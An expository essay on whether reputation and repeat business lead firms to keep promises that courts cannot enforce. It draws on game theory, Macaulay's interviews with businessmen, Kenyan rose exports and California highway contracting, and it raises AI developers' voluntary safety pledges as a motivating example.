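# Does reputation restrain firms that break public commitments? Evidence from contractors, repeat business and AI developers

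## What does it mean for reputation to enforce a promise?

Reputation enforces a promise when a firm keeps it to protect future business rather than from fear of a court. If a firm breaks its word, customers may buy elsewhere, suppliers may want cash in advance and employees may leave. A firm that expects this has a reason to keep its promises even where no judge could make it. Economists, lawyers and sociologists have spent some sixty years studying how strong that reason is. The answer now matters for artificial intelligence too, because AI developers have published pledges about which dangers they will test for and what they will do if they find them. These pledges usually name nobody who could sue if the developer dropped them.

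### The problem of going first

Suppose a buyer pays 100 in advance for a machine part. A sound part is worth 130 to him and costs the seller 80 to make, so if she keeps her promise, he gains 30 and she gains 20. If she instead ships a piece of scrap that costs her nothing, she gains 100 and he loses 100. Suppose also that the two will never meet again, that nobody else will hear of the deal, and that a lawsuit would cost more than the part. Once she has been paid, a seller who cares only about money will ship the scrap. The buyer can work this out in advance, so he keeps his 100, and a trade that would have left the pair 50 better off does not happen.

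Game theorists call this the trust game, after a version that the economist David Kreps introduced. Arce observes in *Taking corporate culture seriously* that the game has only one equilibrium (a pair of plans in which every move is the best one available from that point on), and that in it the players miss out on the gains from trust. He adds that experiments with real players do not bear out this prediction. Many people keep their word to strangers, but the one-shot game is still the right benchmark for a firm because it shows what happens when profit is the only motive.

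Trade can break down without outright fraud. In *Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts*, a review of the economics of contract enforcement, MacLeod (2006) considers a seller who chooses how much care to put into a good. In a single sale at a fixed price, care costs her money and earns her nothing, so she takes none. If the careless version is not worth its cost, buyers stay away and the market closes.

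If the buyer comes back every month, the two can use an arrangement that MacLeod describes. He keeps buying until he receives a bad part, after which each expects the worst of the other and they stop trading. This is two-party punishment, in which only the victim withdraws. The seller has to weigh the 80 she would gain by cheating today against the 20 a month she would lose afterwards. Whether that deters her depends on how often they trade and how much she values later profit. If competition had pushed the price down to 80, the prospect of losing the customer would not deter her, because she would have no profit to lose. Economists call the extra profit that a firm earns from being trusted a rent. They call an informal agreement that both sides keep because they value future business a relational contract.

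A buyer who needs one such part in his life has no later orders to withhold, but he can tell others if the seller cheats him. Under community punishment, people whom the seller never cheated also stop dealing with her. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that self-interested people who keep changing partners can sustain cooperation in this way, because cheating one of them brings sanctions from others. He also showed that a community can do this even when each member knows only his own experience. It works through contagion, in which one act of cheating sets off a spread of uncooperative behavior, presumably harming many innocent people. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, associate contagion with large groups that have limited information. Excluding the offender works best in small groups whose members can observe one another accurately.

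Medieval merchants used both kinds of punishment to stop agents from running off with the goods they carried. According to the historian Avner Greif, whose account MacLeod summarizes, the Maghribi traders relied on their whole community to enforce honesty, while the Genoese paid agents so well that they would not want to lose their posts.

### What Macaulay heard in Wisconsin

The empirical study of the subject starts with Macaulay (1963), *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*. Macaulay, a law professor, asked businessmen how they dealt with one another. He drew on interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, which lasted from half an hour to six hours. All but two of the companies had plants in Wisconsin. Klein (2013), in *ContractsProf Blog Symposium on Stuart Macaulay*, writes that economists and management scholars regard the article as the foundation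 of modern work on relational contracting.

Macaulay found that firms took care over what they were selling and for how much, less care over what would happen if something went wrong, and least of all over whether a court could enforce the deal. Buyers and sellers sent each other printed forms whose small print conflicted. Ten of the 12 purchasing agents said this happened frequently, and they would treat the purchase as complete anyway unless a term was really objectionable. One large manufacturer of packaging checked a sample of its orders from four different years. In 1953, 75 percent of them had no agreed terms or no binding contract at all, and in 1956, the lowest of the four years, the figure was 59.5 percent. The manufacturer had a real stake in these orders, since it could not salvage packaging that carried one customer's design.

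When deals went wrong, businesses rarely turned to the law. "One doesn't run to lawyers if he wants to stay in business," a purchasing agent told Macaulay. Legally, a buyer who cancels an order is in breach and owes the seller for expenses and lost profit. But all ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked expected to be able to cancel freely if they covered major expenses such as scrapped steel, and all 17 salespeople he asked said they often had to accept this. Only five of 12 purchasing agents and two of ten sales managers had ever been in a contract dispute where lawyers negotiated for both sides, and none of these 22 people had been in one that went through trial. Macaulay also mentions a large commercial law firm, with over 40 lawyers, that tried only about six contract cases a year.

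The interviewees described both kinds of punishment. Sellers wanted repeat orders, and some industrial buyers graded each supplier on a report card sent to its top management. Sellers also worried about what Macaulay called their "general business reputation." Purchasing agents gossiped at trade association meetings, executives talked at country clubs, and a buyer who paid late risked a bad report from the credit-rating service Dun and Bradstreet. A seller with a poor reputation might have to offer steep discounts to stay in business.

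The exceptions also fit the pattern. Macaulay thought that perhaps the most common business contract case to reach the appeal courts was a dealer suing a manufacturer that had terminated his franchise. The dealer has often lost a great deal of money, and he no longer has future business with the manufacturer to protect by staying out of court.

Macaulay called his findings tentative and warned that sampling bias could be considerable. Seventeen of the companies made machinery, and none made food, textiles or petroleum products. A larger difficulty is that lawsuits could be rare for several reasons, some of which Macaulay lists. Most manufactured goods can pass or fail a test, which leaves little room for honest disagreement. Salesmen and purchasing agents might have known each other for up to 25 years. Most people in business thought they ought to honor their commitments. A legal right can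 also shape a negotiation even if nobody mentions it. We can't tell from the interviews how many promises would have failed if nobody had feared losing orders, but they do show that a large volume of trade went on with little help from the courts, among people who believed their future business depended on how they behaved.

### Costs, victims and promises

Here, a breach is a failure to do what one promised, whether or not a court could enforce the promise. It can cost a firm money in two ways. The first is through damages or a regulator's fine. MacLeod gives the example of a seller who promises fresh fruit for seven in the morning and delivers it on time but substandard. A court would normally award the buyer the difference in value, but he would sue only if that exceeded the cost of suing. A $100 defect is rarely worth the trouble, while a $10,000 one probably is. The second is the reputational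 cost, which is what the seller loses because people buy less from her afterwards, or buy only on worse terms. A firm that pays a heavy fine but then sells as much as before at the same prices has borne no reputational cost. MacLeod (2007), in *Reputations, relationships, and contract enforcement*, describes this cost as a loss of reputation and of future access to the market.

Only a firm's counterparties can impose that penalty, because they deal with the firm directly and have something to withdraw. They include its customers, suppliers, lenders, investors and employees. A third party has nothing to withdraw. If a paint factory breaks a promise to keep its waste out of the river, the village downstream is harmed, but the villagers were never going to buy much paint. They can complain, and the factory's customers may care on their behalf, but the punishment then depends on customers who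 did not feel the harm themselves. Enforcement was easier in every case Macaulay described, because the firm that suffered from a late delivery was the same firm that placed the next order.

Promises also differ in whether the law enforces them and to whom they are made. American lawyers define a contract as a promise for which the law provides a remedy if it is broken. Many of the Wisconsin deals did not meet that definition, but each had a known recipient who would notice if the steel did not arrive. A public pledge is made to the world at large, usually without a contract or a named beneficiary, and a firm may be able to break one without losing any orders.

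The wording of a promise affects what can damage the reputation of whoever makes it. A fruit seller who promises sound fruit damages her name whenever a crate spoils, but if she promises a refund for spoiled fruit, she damages it only by refusing to pay. MacLeod concludes that the terms of an agreement determine what counts as breach and therefore whose reputation is at risk. He also cites the judge and scholar Richard Posner for the view that clear written terms can be worth having even when nobody intends to go to court. The same should hold for a pledge, because people will struggle to hold a breach against the firm if they cannot say what would count as one.

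### Five requirements

For reputation to restrain a firm, five things have to be true together.

1. Someone notices the breach. MacLeod discusses a model of car repair in which a dishonest mechanic sells a costly job that the car did not need. The customer drives away in a working car, just as he would have from an honest garage, and learns nothing.

2. People blame the firm for it. The fruit in MacLeod's example spoiled because the truck's cooling unit failed by accident, and a fair-minded buyer might let that pass. Blame is harder still to assign in work such as research, where failure is the normal result even of honest effort.

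3. The news reaches those who matter, meaning the firm's present and prospective counterparties. Wisconsin had its gossip and its credit reports. Following the outcome of other people's transactions is otherwise expensive, and most buyers will not do it.

4. Those people are able and willing to withdraw. Macaulay noted that a seller might own a process that the buyer needed, or be one of the few firms with the skill to make the item, and that in the shortages after the Second World War it was sellers who rationed goods to buyers. Willingness can fail even where there are other suppliers. The breach is in the past, both sides could still profit from trading, and if a firm expects its customers to reason this way, their threat to leave loses its force.

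5. What they withdraw is worth more to the firm than the breach gained it. The seller of machine parts makes 80 by cheating and 20 on each honest order, so the loss of one or two orders will not stop her. Nor will the loss of any number if she is about to leave the trade.

The fifth requirement is harder to meet when the earlier ones hold only sometimes. If the seller expects one breach in four to be discovered, the business she could lose must be worth more than four times what she gains by cheating.

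### Reading the cost from share prices

Much of the evidence on what a breach costs a firm comes from event studies, which measure how news changes a firm's stock market value. As MacKinlay (1997) explains in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, the method assumes that investors reprice a share as soon as they learn something that bears on the firm's prospects. The researcher uses earlier months to estimate how the share usually moves with the market, then subtracts the return that this pattern predicts from the actual return to get the abnormal return. If a share that usually matches the market falls 3 percent on a day when the market falls 1 percent, its abnormal return is −2 percent. MacKinlay illustrates the method with 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 firms in the Dow Jones Industrial index. On the day of the announcement, the average abnormal return was 0.965 percent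 when earnings beat the forecast by more than 2.5 percent, and −0.679 percent when they fell short by more than that. Shares move for many reasons, so a single event is weak evidence and researchers average over many. After a scandal, the abnormal return also includes the fines and damages that investors expect the firm to pay, and a researcher has to subtract those before calling the rest a reputational cost.

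## When does future business make it worth keeping a promise?

Economists use an inequality to compare what a firm would gain by breaking a promise with the future business it would lose. Much of the theory of reputation is about what determines the quantities in that inequality.

### The self-enforcement condition

Suppose a firm earns a rent of π every year because its customers trust it. This year it can make an extra one-time gain of g by breaking a promise.

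A rent that arrives next year is worth less than one that arrives today, because money in hand can earn interest and because the firm may have closed by then. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much less. If a firm can earn 5 percent on its money and has a 10 percent chance of closing each year, a dollar of next year's profit is worth 0.9/1.05 to it today, or about 86 cents, so its δ is about 0.86. A dollar of profit two years away is worth δ², and so on. Added up, the future rents are worth

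π(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = πδ/(1 − δ).

A breach puts only part of this at risk. People notice the breach and blame the firm for it with probability q. If they do, the firm loses a share s of its business for good, and s depends on how far the news travels and on how many of those who hear it are able and willing to leave. The firm therefore keeps its word if

q·s·π·δ/(1 − δ) ≥ g.

This is the self-enforcement condition. Suppose the rent is 20 and the firm would gain 30 by breaching. If people are certain to notice and every customer then leaves, q and s are both 1, and the condition reduces to 20δ ≥ 30(1 − δ), so δ must be at least 0.6. If people notice only half the time and only half the business then leaves, the expected loss falls to a quarter and δ must be at least 0.86. The firm with the 10 percent chance of closing would be almost exactly at that threshold.

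If a single breach is unprofitable, a series of breaches is too, provided that the gain from a breach shrinks in proportion to the firm's business. The firm then faces the same choice next year as it does now, so looking at a single breach doesn't understate the temptation.

Whether a promise is worth keeping can depend heavily on the length of a period, which here is the time between orders. The seller of machine parts in the earlier example gains 80 by shipping scrap and earns 20 on an honest order, so with q and s at 1 she needs a δ of at least 0.8 from one order to the next. If the buyer comes back every month, her δ might be around 0.99, and she does better by shipping sound parts. If he comes back every ten years, interest of 5 percent a year alone brings δ down to 0.61, and she ships the scrap.

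How long customers stay away also matters. If the firm with a rent of 20 and a gain of 30 loses all its customers but they return after two years, it needs a δ of at least 0.82, rather than 0.6, for keeping its promise to be worthwhile. If they return after one year, it loses at most 20, so no δ is high enough. Customers often have good reasons to forgive, which weakens the threat. The same inequality applies to a steelmaker's delivery date and an AI developer's safety pledge, though q and s may be much harder to estimate for the pledge.

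### Why the price has to exceed the cost

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, built their theory around the point that a seller of machine parts whose price only covers her costs has no profit to lose. They otherwise made reputation as strong a restraint as they could. In their model, courts enforce nothing and managers care only about money, but if a firm cheats one customer, all customers know by the next period and never again trust it on quality, so q and s in the notation above are both 1.

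The prospect of future business doesn't stop firms in a perfectly competitive market from cheating. An honest firm earns no more than it could in another business, while one that sells shoddy goods at the high-quality price makes a profit for one period. Buyers expect this, so they refuse to pay more than the price of the lowest quality, which they can check before they buy. As a result, nobody cheats them, but they can't get the better good even if they are willing to pay what it costs to make.

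A price above cost solves the problem by giving the firm future profits that it would lose by cheating. Klein and Leffler call the premium "protection money" that consumers pay to induce the firm to perform. A higher price also makes cheating more profitable, and a cheat who can make shoddy goods cheaply will want to sell more of them. But an honest firm collects each extra dollar of price in every period, while a cheat collects it only once. At a real interest rate of 5 percent, a high enough premium will therefore keep firms honest unless a cheat would expand output by more than 20 times what it would otherwise have produced, which Klein and Leffler consider unusual.

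A firm that expects demand to grow needs a smaller premium, because it has more future sales to protect. By the same reasoning, a firm in a shrinking market would need a larger one. Some premiums are too high to be worth paying. If two cheap shirts are as good as one well-made shirt, buyers will take the cheap shirts and there will be no market for guaranteed quality. Buyers of medicines can't substitute quantity for quality so easily, so they will pay more for a product they can trust.

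The idea that trust requires high pay is old. Klein and Leffler quote Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than other workmen of equal skill because people entrusted them with precious metals.

Rents of this kind should attract competitors, but in Klein and Leffler's model newcomers can't eliminate the rents by undercutting the old firms, because buyers read a low price as a sign that the seller intends to cheat. Allen (1984) showed similarly in *Reputation and Product Quality* that no firm cuts its price, because buyers know that a lower price would make low quality the more profitable choice. Klein and Leffler conclude that firms instead compete by spending money on things that are worthless to them if their customers leave, such as a logo, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. Firms keep spending until entering the industry is no more profitable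 than staying out.

So a firm can have a lot to lose without being unusually profitable. Once it has paid for the sign, the premium on each sale is its return on that spending, and the return stops if customers stop coming. Klein and Leffler compare the spending to collateral. They think this is one reason firms advertise, since buyers who see an expensive campaign can infer that the firm expects future sales to pay for it. Equipment that is hard to resell also serves partly as collateral. They also point to franchise chains that own the land under each outlet but require the franchisee to pay for the fixtures, so a franchisee who loses his franchise for cutting corners loses the fixtures too.

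In this model, buyers know the firms' costs and can calculate which promises are worth keeping, so a breach never surprises them. Real buyers know much less, and when they can't tell whether a high price reflects a good margin or inefficiency, they will sometimes trust the wrong seller.

MacLeod concludes that, in general, where agreements are costly to enforce, trade must leave somebody a rent, so markets can't be perfectly competitive. He also describes a second approach, which he traces to the economist Telser. The analyst starts with what the buyer and seller can each do and observe, then checks whether their trade produces enough total gain. If it does, they can find some efficient relational contract, whose form depends on how they divide the gain. The rent need not go to the seller. If the buyer keeps most of the gain, for example, he might promise to pay after delivery, and then his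 promise needs protecting.

### The premium as a return on a good name

In Shapiro (1983), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, the premium is large enough both to deter cheating and to repay the firm for building its reputation. The working paper behind the article, Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derives the premium from two requirements.

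The first is that a firm with a good name should not want to cash it in. Say that a sound good costs c to make, the worst good that anyone may sell costs c₀, and the interest rate per period is r. If the price is p, a firm that stays honest earns p − c now and in every later period, which is worth (p − c)(1 + r)/r. A firm that cheats earns p − c₀ once and then leaves the market. Honesty pays at least as well if

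p ≥ c + r(c − c₀).

This is the self-enforcement condition again, with q and s equal to 1. The rent, p − c, must be at least r times the gain from a breach, c − c₀. The machine part costs 80 to make if it is sound and nothing if it is scrap, so at an interest rate of 10 percent between orders, its price must be at least 88.

The second requirement is that a firm entering the market should expect only to break even over its life. Nobody trusts a new firm, so it has to sell its first sound part at the price of scrap and loses 80 on it. After that it earns a premium of 8 on every order, which is exactly a 10 percent return on the 80. If the premium were any higher, more firms would enter. The two requirements together fix the price at 88.

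Shapiro then considers slower and less reliable detection. If customers take three periods to discover a product's quality, the premium has to be about three times as large. If they discover it only half the time, the premium has to be twice as large, or 16 on the machine part. Infrequent purchases have the same effect as slow detection, because a firm that cheats can profit for longer before it loses customers.

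A legal minimum standard lowers the premium. Suppose a regulator bans scrap and the worst legal part costs 50 to make. Cheating now saves the seller 30 instead of 80, so a premium of 3 is enough to deter it. Buyers who would have been content with a worse part lose out, as Shapiro notes, but other buyers pay a smaller premium. Even a crude legal rule that doesn't require high quality therefore helps firms keep their promises to provide it, although courts and reputation are often thought of as substitutes.

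### When everyone knows the last period

All of this assumes that every sale might be followed by another. Suppose instead that the seller of machine parts will retire after her tenth order, and that she and the buyer both know it. She would ship scrap on the tenth order because she has no later business to protect, so he won't pay for that order in advance. The tenth order won't take place whatever she does on the ninth, so she would ship scrap on the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier order, back to the first, so they never trade.

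Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. Klein and Leffler recognized that it would ruin their mechanism, since no premium is high enough to keep a firm honest in its final period. They also pointed out that the argument works only if everyone knows a date after which the firm will not produce. If customers know only that the firm will close eventually, some will have the bad luck to buy in its last period, but buying can still be a good bet on average. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds can make cooperation possible.

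The prediction is also hard to believe when the end is known but distant. *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky 2024), a set of MIT lecture notes, illustrates this with a puzzle devised by Selten. A chain store faces a long series of potential competitors, one in each town. It can fight an entrant, which hurts both, or accommodate it. Backward induction implies that every competitor enters and that the store never fights. But suppose there are 1,000 towns and the store has fought each of the first 100 entrants. The theory still predicts that competitor 101 will enter and expect to be accommodated, even though the same prediction was wrong for all 100 entrants before it.

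### A small doubt about the firm

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows how cooperation can be rational even when players know how many rounds they will play. In the prisoners' dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the paper's version, each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets more than 1 and the other gets less than 0. When the number of rounds is known, backward induction implies that both should defect every time, yet people in experiments commonly cooperate for a while and do better as a result.

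The one change Kreps and colleagues made was to let the second player believe there is a small chance that the first does not calculate and can only play tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's previous move. If a calculating first player defects against a partner who has just cooperated, he reveals that he is not a tit-for-tat player, and both defect from then on. While many rounds remain, he therefore does better by behaving exactly as a tit-for-tat player would. The second player can work out that he may be pretending, but still benefits from cooperating.

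They proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that does not depend on the game's length. Suppose a lone defector gets 1.5, the victim gets −1, and the chance of a tit-for-tat player is 10 percent. Their formula then guarantees that the calculating player imitates tit-for-tat while more than 72 rounds remain, whether the game has 100 rounds or 10,000. They note that their limits are loose, so cooperation may last longer than the formula guarantees. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model in the laboratory and concluded that it predicted behavior well.

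Only some kinds of doubt about a player have this effect, however. Kreps and colleagues also considered a player who might enjoy cooperating with someone who cooperates. If only one player could be like this, both still defect throughout. If either could be, cooperation becomes possible but is not guaranteed. Wolitzky observes that in the chain store's case, a small chance that the store always accommodates its rivals makes no difference.

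In Klein and Leffler's model, a firm has a good reputation if customers expect it to keep behaving as it has, but in models like that of Kreps and colleagues, reputation is the probability that customers assign to the firm being a type that always keeps its word. The second definition allows stronger predictions, as Fudenberg and Levine (1989) showed in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* for a firm that deals with a long series of one-time customers.

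*Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) describes a game in which a firm chooses high or low effort each day, and a new customer chooses between its expensive and cheap products without seeing that effort. The customer wants the expensive product only if effort is high. Selling the expensive product earns the firm 2 with high effort and 3 with low effort. Selling the cheap one earns it 0 with high effort and 1 with low effort. If customers would stop trusting the firm after it slacks, slacking gains it 1 today and costs it 1 on every later day. It therefore keeps a promise of high effort if δ, the value it places on the next day's profit relative to today's, is at least 0.5. Even then, customers may expect low effort, in which case they buy the cheap product and the firm earns more by slacking.

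Now suppose customers believe there is a 1 percent chance that the firm is a type that always works hard. They buy the expensive product whenever they think high effort is at least as likely as not. If they think it is less likely than that and the firm works hard anyway, the probability they assign to the hardworking type more than doubles. It rises from 1 percent to over 2, then over 4, and after six such surprises it exceeds 64 percent, which is enough for them to buy the expensive product. A firm that works hard every day will therefore sell the cheap product on at most six days. If the firm is patient enough, those six days hardly affect how it values its earnings overall, so no equilibrium can leave it much worse off than earning 2 every day.

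This result rules out the equilibrium in which nobody trusts the firm. It holds however small customers' initial doubt that the firm is purely self-interested, although the firm must be more patient when the doubt is smaller. It also holds if customers think the firm might be of various other strange kinds, as long as the reliably hardworking kind is among them. It doesn't apply if customers are certain that the firm is purely self-interested, or if the firm may not last. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) emphasizes that the argument depends on the firm expecting with high probability to play for arbitrarily many periods.

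### Why such reputations fade

Customers seldom see how much effort a firm makes. A diner can tell whether a meal was good, but even a careful kitchen sometimes serves a bad one. Levine and Fudenberg extended their result to this case in 1992, showing that a patient firm can still expect, at the start, an average payoff close to what it would get if it could bind itself to high effort. But Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that the reputation behind that payoff can't last. If customers see conduct only imperfectly, and the firm would gain by slacking on any single day, they will eventually learn that it is not the type that always works hard.

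A firm with a good reputation loses little from a small lapse. Suppose a restaurant has served good meals for years. One bad meal barely changes what diners think of it, because they put it down to bad luck. The chef can therefore make less effort one evening with almost no harm to the restaurant's reputation, and a profit-seeking chef will. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) explain in a working paper that many such lapses together reveal a lot, because the restaurant serves bad meals slightly more often than a truly dedicated one would, and over a long enough time diners can see the difference.

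If diners could watch the kitchen, the chef's reputation could last forever. He would not risk a single lapse, because it would expose him as an ordinary profit-seeker and diners would never trust him again. Imperfect observation protects a firm from the consequences of small breaches, and this protection eventually undermines its reputation.

How much this costs the firm depends on how well customers can judge its effort from the meals. If a meal is good 90 percent of the time with high effort and 50 percent without, a firm that customers know to be an ordinary profit-seeker can average at most 1.75 a day in Mailath's game, rather than 2. The average is lower because customers have to react to bad meals to give the firm a reason to work, and some bad meals happen even when the firm did its best. A patient enough firm can expect to average more than 1.75 if customers don't yet know what kind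 of firm it is, but it can no longer do so once they learn that it is an ordinary profit-seeker.

These results are consistent because they concern different stages of a firm's life. A firm's discounted average payoff depends mostly on its early periods, roughly the first hundred if δ is 0.99, and the fading may come long after that. But the later stage is what matters to somebody deciding whether to rely on an old and respected firm.

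Some old firms do have good reputations, so something must sustain them. Cripps and colleagues suspect that customers' uncertainty about firms keeps renewing itself, and Wolitzky describes two ways economists have modeled this. In a 2012 model by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, the firm's type has a small, constant chance of changing in each period, as it might with new owners or managers. Customers can therefore never be quite sure what type of firm they are dealing with, and even a small chance of change restores the firm's incentive to maintain a good reputation. In a 2014 model by Liu and Skrzypacz, customers remember only the firm's most recent conduct. Their trust gradually recovers after the firm exploits them, and once they no longer remember the offense, the firm exploits them again.

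### What the folk theorem does and does not show

A firm that customers trust will want to keep their trust when the self-enforcement condition holds, but the condition doesn't determine whether customers trust the firm to begin with. In the version of Mailath's game where customers know the firm's type, every average payoff to the firm from 1 to 2 is possible in equilibrium once δ reaches 0.5. The firm earns 2 if it always works hard and customers always buy the expensive product. It earns 1 if it never works hard and customers never buy that product, and both are still behaving sensibly given what the other does.

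This is an instance of the folk theorem, a family of results about repeated games. Roughly, if the players are patient enough, any outcome that gives each of them more than some minimum can be an equilibrium. In the version Manea states in *Reputation*, one long-lived player meets a succession of short-lived ones, and any payoff above the long-lived player's minimum is sustainable if δ is high enough. The folk theorem proves that repeated dealing permits cooperation, though people sometimes cite it as proof that repeated dealing produces cooperation. Repeated dealing also permits many other outcomes, and more patience does not narrow the range.

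Doubt about the firm's type narrows the range of possible outcomes only under the conditions already described, which leave out the important case of customers who expect to keep buying. In Levine and Fudenberg's model, each customer buys once and never looks ahead, but the purchasing agents Macaulay interviewed in Wisconsin expected to deal with the same suppliers for years. Such a customer may worry that the supplier will behave well only until the customer is committed. Wolitzky gives an example, due to Cripps and Thomas, in which two equally patient players each earn 1 if both choose a particular action and nothing otherwise. Although their interests coincide and each has a small chance of being committed to that action, in some equilibria both earn almost nothing.

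Theory is therefore more useful for predicting where reputation will fail than where it will succeed. If a firm earns no rent, or everyone knows when it will close, or nobody can tell that it broke its word, then future business gives it no reason to be honest. If it keeps its promises anyway, it must have some other reason. If the condition holds, the firm may or may not keep its word, depending on what its customers expect of it, so one has to look at how actual firms and customers behave.

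## Does repeat business keep trading partners honest?

Firms that expect more business from each other treat each other better, but one reason they seldom cheat is that they avoid deals in which cheating would be too profitable. Economists found this hard to show because the self-enforcement condition compares what a firm could have gained by cheating with what the relationship was worth to it, and companies record neither amount.

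Early surveys looked for indirect signs of trust, such as trade credit. Few suppliers would deliver goods before being paid if they distrusted the customer. McMillan and Woodruff (1999), in *Interfirm Relationships and Informal Credit in Vietnam*, found evidence that long-term relationships make trade credit easier to get where firms can't rely on formal contracts. Banerjee and Duflo (2000), in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, found that the kind of contract an Indian software firm worked under varied strongly with the firm's age, and inferred that reputation was important. Both results suggest that a longer record or more expected business makes others more willing to accept a firm's promises. But as Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015) point out in *The Value of Relationships*, both studies used surveys that compared different firms, so they could not control for unobserved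 differences between them. An older software firm may get different terms because clients have learned to trust it, or because it was always more competent than its rivals.

### Measuring the temptation in Kenyan roses

Macchiavello and Morjaria studied Kenyan rose exports, a trade in which outsiders can calculate the gain from cheating. Kenya has about 100 established flower exporters, and roses make up about 80 percent of its cut-flower exports. An exporter can sell roses at the Dutch auctions, which grade the flowers and make sure the seller gets paid, or ship them directly to a foreign buyer, usually a wholesaler. In direct trade, the buyer can refuse to pay and claim that the roses arrived in poor condition, and a court would have no practical way to check. Of 74 producers in the survey, only 32 had a written contract with their main buyer, and fewer than a third of those contracts covered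 volumes, quality or delivery schedules.

Direct buyers usually pay the same price all season, while the auction price varies. Around Valentine's Day, the auction price is about 40 percent higher than in an average week, according to *Relational Contracts* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2023), a review of recent research. Suppose an exporter has promised a wholesaler 100,000 roses at 10 cents each, and the auction price is 14 cents. She would gain €4,000 by sending the roses to the auction. If she delivers them, the wholesaler would gain €10,000 by not paying. For both to keep their promises, the relationship must be worth at least €4,000 to her and €10,000 to him. These gains total €14,000, the shipment's auction value, so anyone who knows the quantity and the auction price can calculate g, the gain from a breach in the self-enforcement condition.

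The 2015 study used four years of customs records to do this calculation for actual partners. It concentrated on 189 relationships between 56 exporters and 71 buyers, with an average of 310 shipments per relationship. In the season before the 2008 election violence, the average relationship was worth at least 3.8 weeks of its revenue to the exporter and buyer combined, and at least 1.6 weeks to the exporter alone.

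Macchiavello and Morjaria tested whether fear of cheating limited how much the partners traded. If the value of future trade is only just enough to deter cheating, an unexpected rise in the auction price makes cheating worthwhile unless the partners trade fewer roses. They must trade about 1 percent less for each 1 percent rise in price to keep the gain from cheating constant. In the week when the temptation was greatest, the quantity actually fell by 0.94 percent for each 1 percent rise, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. Partners were also no more likely to stop trading in weeks when auction prices were high.

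These exporters and buyers mostly kept their promises, partly by promising less than they would have liked. If the condition only just holds, the estimates measure the full value of the relationship rather than a minimum. An exporter who broke a promise would then lose a relationship worth less than two weeks of revenue from that buyer. That is enough to protect one week's flowers, but not a promise she could break for a month's revenue.

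The value of a relationship also grew with experience. Within the same relationship, a 10 percent increase in past shipments was associated with a value about 6 percent higher. The simplest theory of relational contracts predicts no growth, because partners who know each other's motives can settle on the best arrangement from the start. One would expect growth if buyers were gradually learning which exporters were reliable, as in the models where customers are unsure of a firm's type. But partners might also trade more as they get better at working together, and records from ordinary seasons could not rule out this explanation.

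### Which buyers came first during the violence

After a disputed presidential election in December 2007, ethnic violence broke out in some of Kenya's flower-growing regions but not in others. Forty-two of the 74 producers were in the affected regions, and on average half of their workers were missing. None of the 74 had expected or planned for this. With Valentine's Day a few weeks away, the producers in those regions had too few roses for all their buyers and had to choose whom to supply.

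Exporters put their direct buyers first. Sales to the auctions fell by about 50 percent, while deliveries to direct buyers fell by only about 16 percent, even though the auctions were paying more than most direct buyers. Exporters could also spend money to keep their workers, for example by setting up camps for people in danger. Producers that sold only to the auctions lost a larger share of their workers than producers that sold only to direct buyers, by about 40 percentage points after controlling for location and for differences in the firms and their workforces. Without most of those controls, the gap was 17 points and not statistically significant, and the sample was only 42 firms, so the evidence on workers is weaker than the evidence on sales.

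Exporters protected some direct buyers more than others. In the affected regions, reliability rose with the number of shipments the partners had already made, up to about 500, and then fell. About a quarter of the relationships there were past that point. Macchiavello and Morjaria found no such pattern in the unaffected regions. They argue that a young relationship is not yet worth much effort, while a missed delivery during a riot would hardly change a buyer's opinion of an exporter with a very long record. The respected restaurant in the previous section could risk a bad evening for the same reason.

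The longest-standing buyers might instead have forgiven exporters in a crisis as a form of mutual insurance. Macchiavello and Morjaria concede that insurance is difficult to rule out but think it unlikely to explain what happened. More valuable relationships tended to have more reliable deliveries, not less reliable ones, and buyers didn't pay higher prices to help exporters through the violence.

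Buyers reacted to missed deliveries. In the regions affected by the violence, 16 of the 94 relationships ended before the next season, compared with 8 of 95 elsewhere. Less reliable exporters in the affected regions were more likely to lose a buyer. A buyer in Amsterdam might know about the violence but be unable to tell how hard an exporter had tried to deliver. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, total sales returned to their previous volume the next season.

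### What happens when no more work is coming

All the Kenyan partners could expect to keep trading. *Self-Enforcing Agreements and Relational Contracting* (Gil and Marion, 2013) examines whether the prospect of future work is what makes a relationship valuable, using highway construction in California, where the amount of upcoming work varies by place and year.

A contractor that bids for a state highway job must name its main subcontractors in the bid. Plans often change once work begins, and a subcontractor can then work slowly or demand extra money, because replacing it halfway through would be expensive. A contractor that trusts its subcontractors can bid lower because it doesn't need to allow for this risk. These promises are between private firms, so how public agencies treat contractors who cheat them is a separate question.

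*The Role of Repeated Interactions* (Gil and Marion, 2009), the working paper behind the article, covers 5,120 contracts from 1996 to 2005, with more than 26,000 bids from 1,735 contractors. For each bid, Gil and Marion counted how often the contractor had used the same subcontractors on earlier jobs it had won, and how many contracts the state would offer in the same district after the job was due to finish. The state's need for roads doesn't depend on how well a contractor gets along with its paving firm. In most industries, a count of future work would be misleading, because partners who work well together give each other more business, so good conduct would cause the future work rather than the other way round.

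Contractors bid lower when they had worked with their subcontractors before, but only if the state offered more contracts in the district within the following year. Otherwise, past dealings had no detectable effect on the bid. This is strong evidence that having learned to work together does not alone explain the lower bids, since the firms would still have that skill on their last job. The 20 most active firms showed the same pattern when deciding whether to bid at all.

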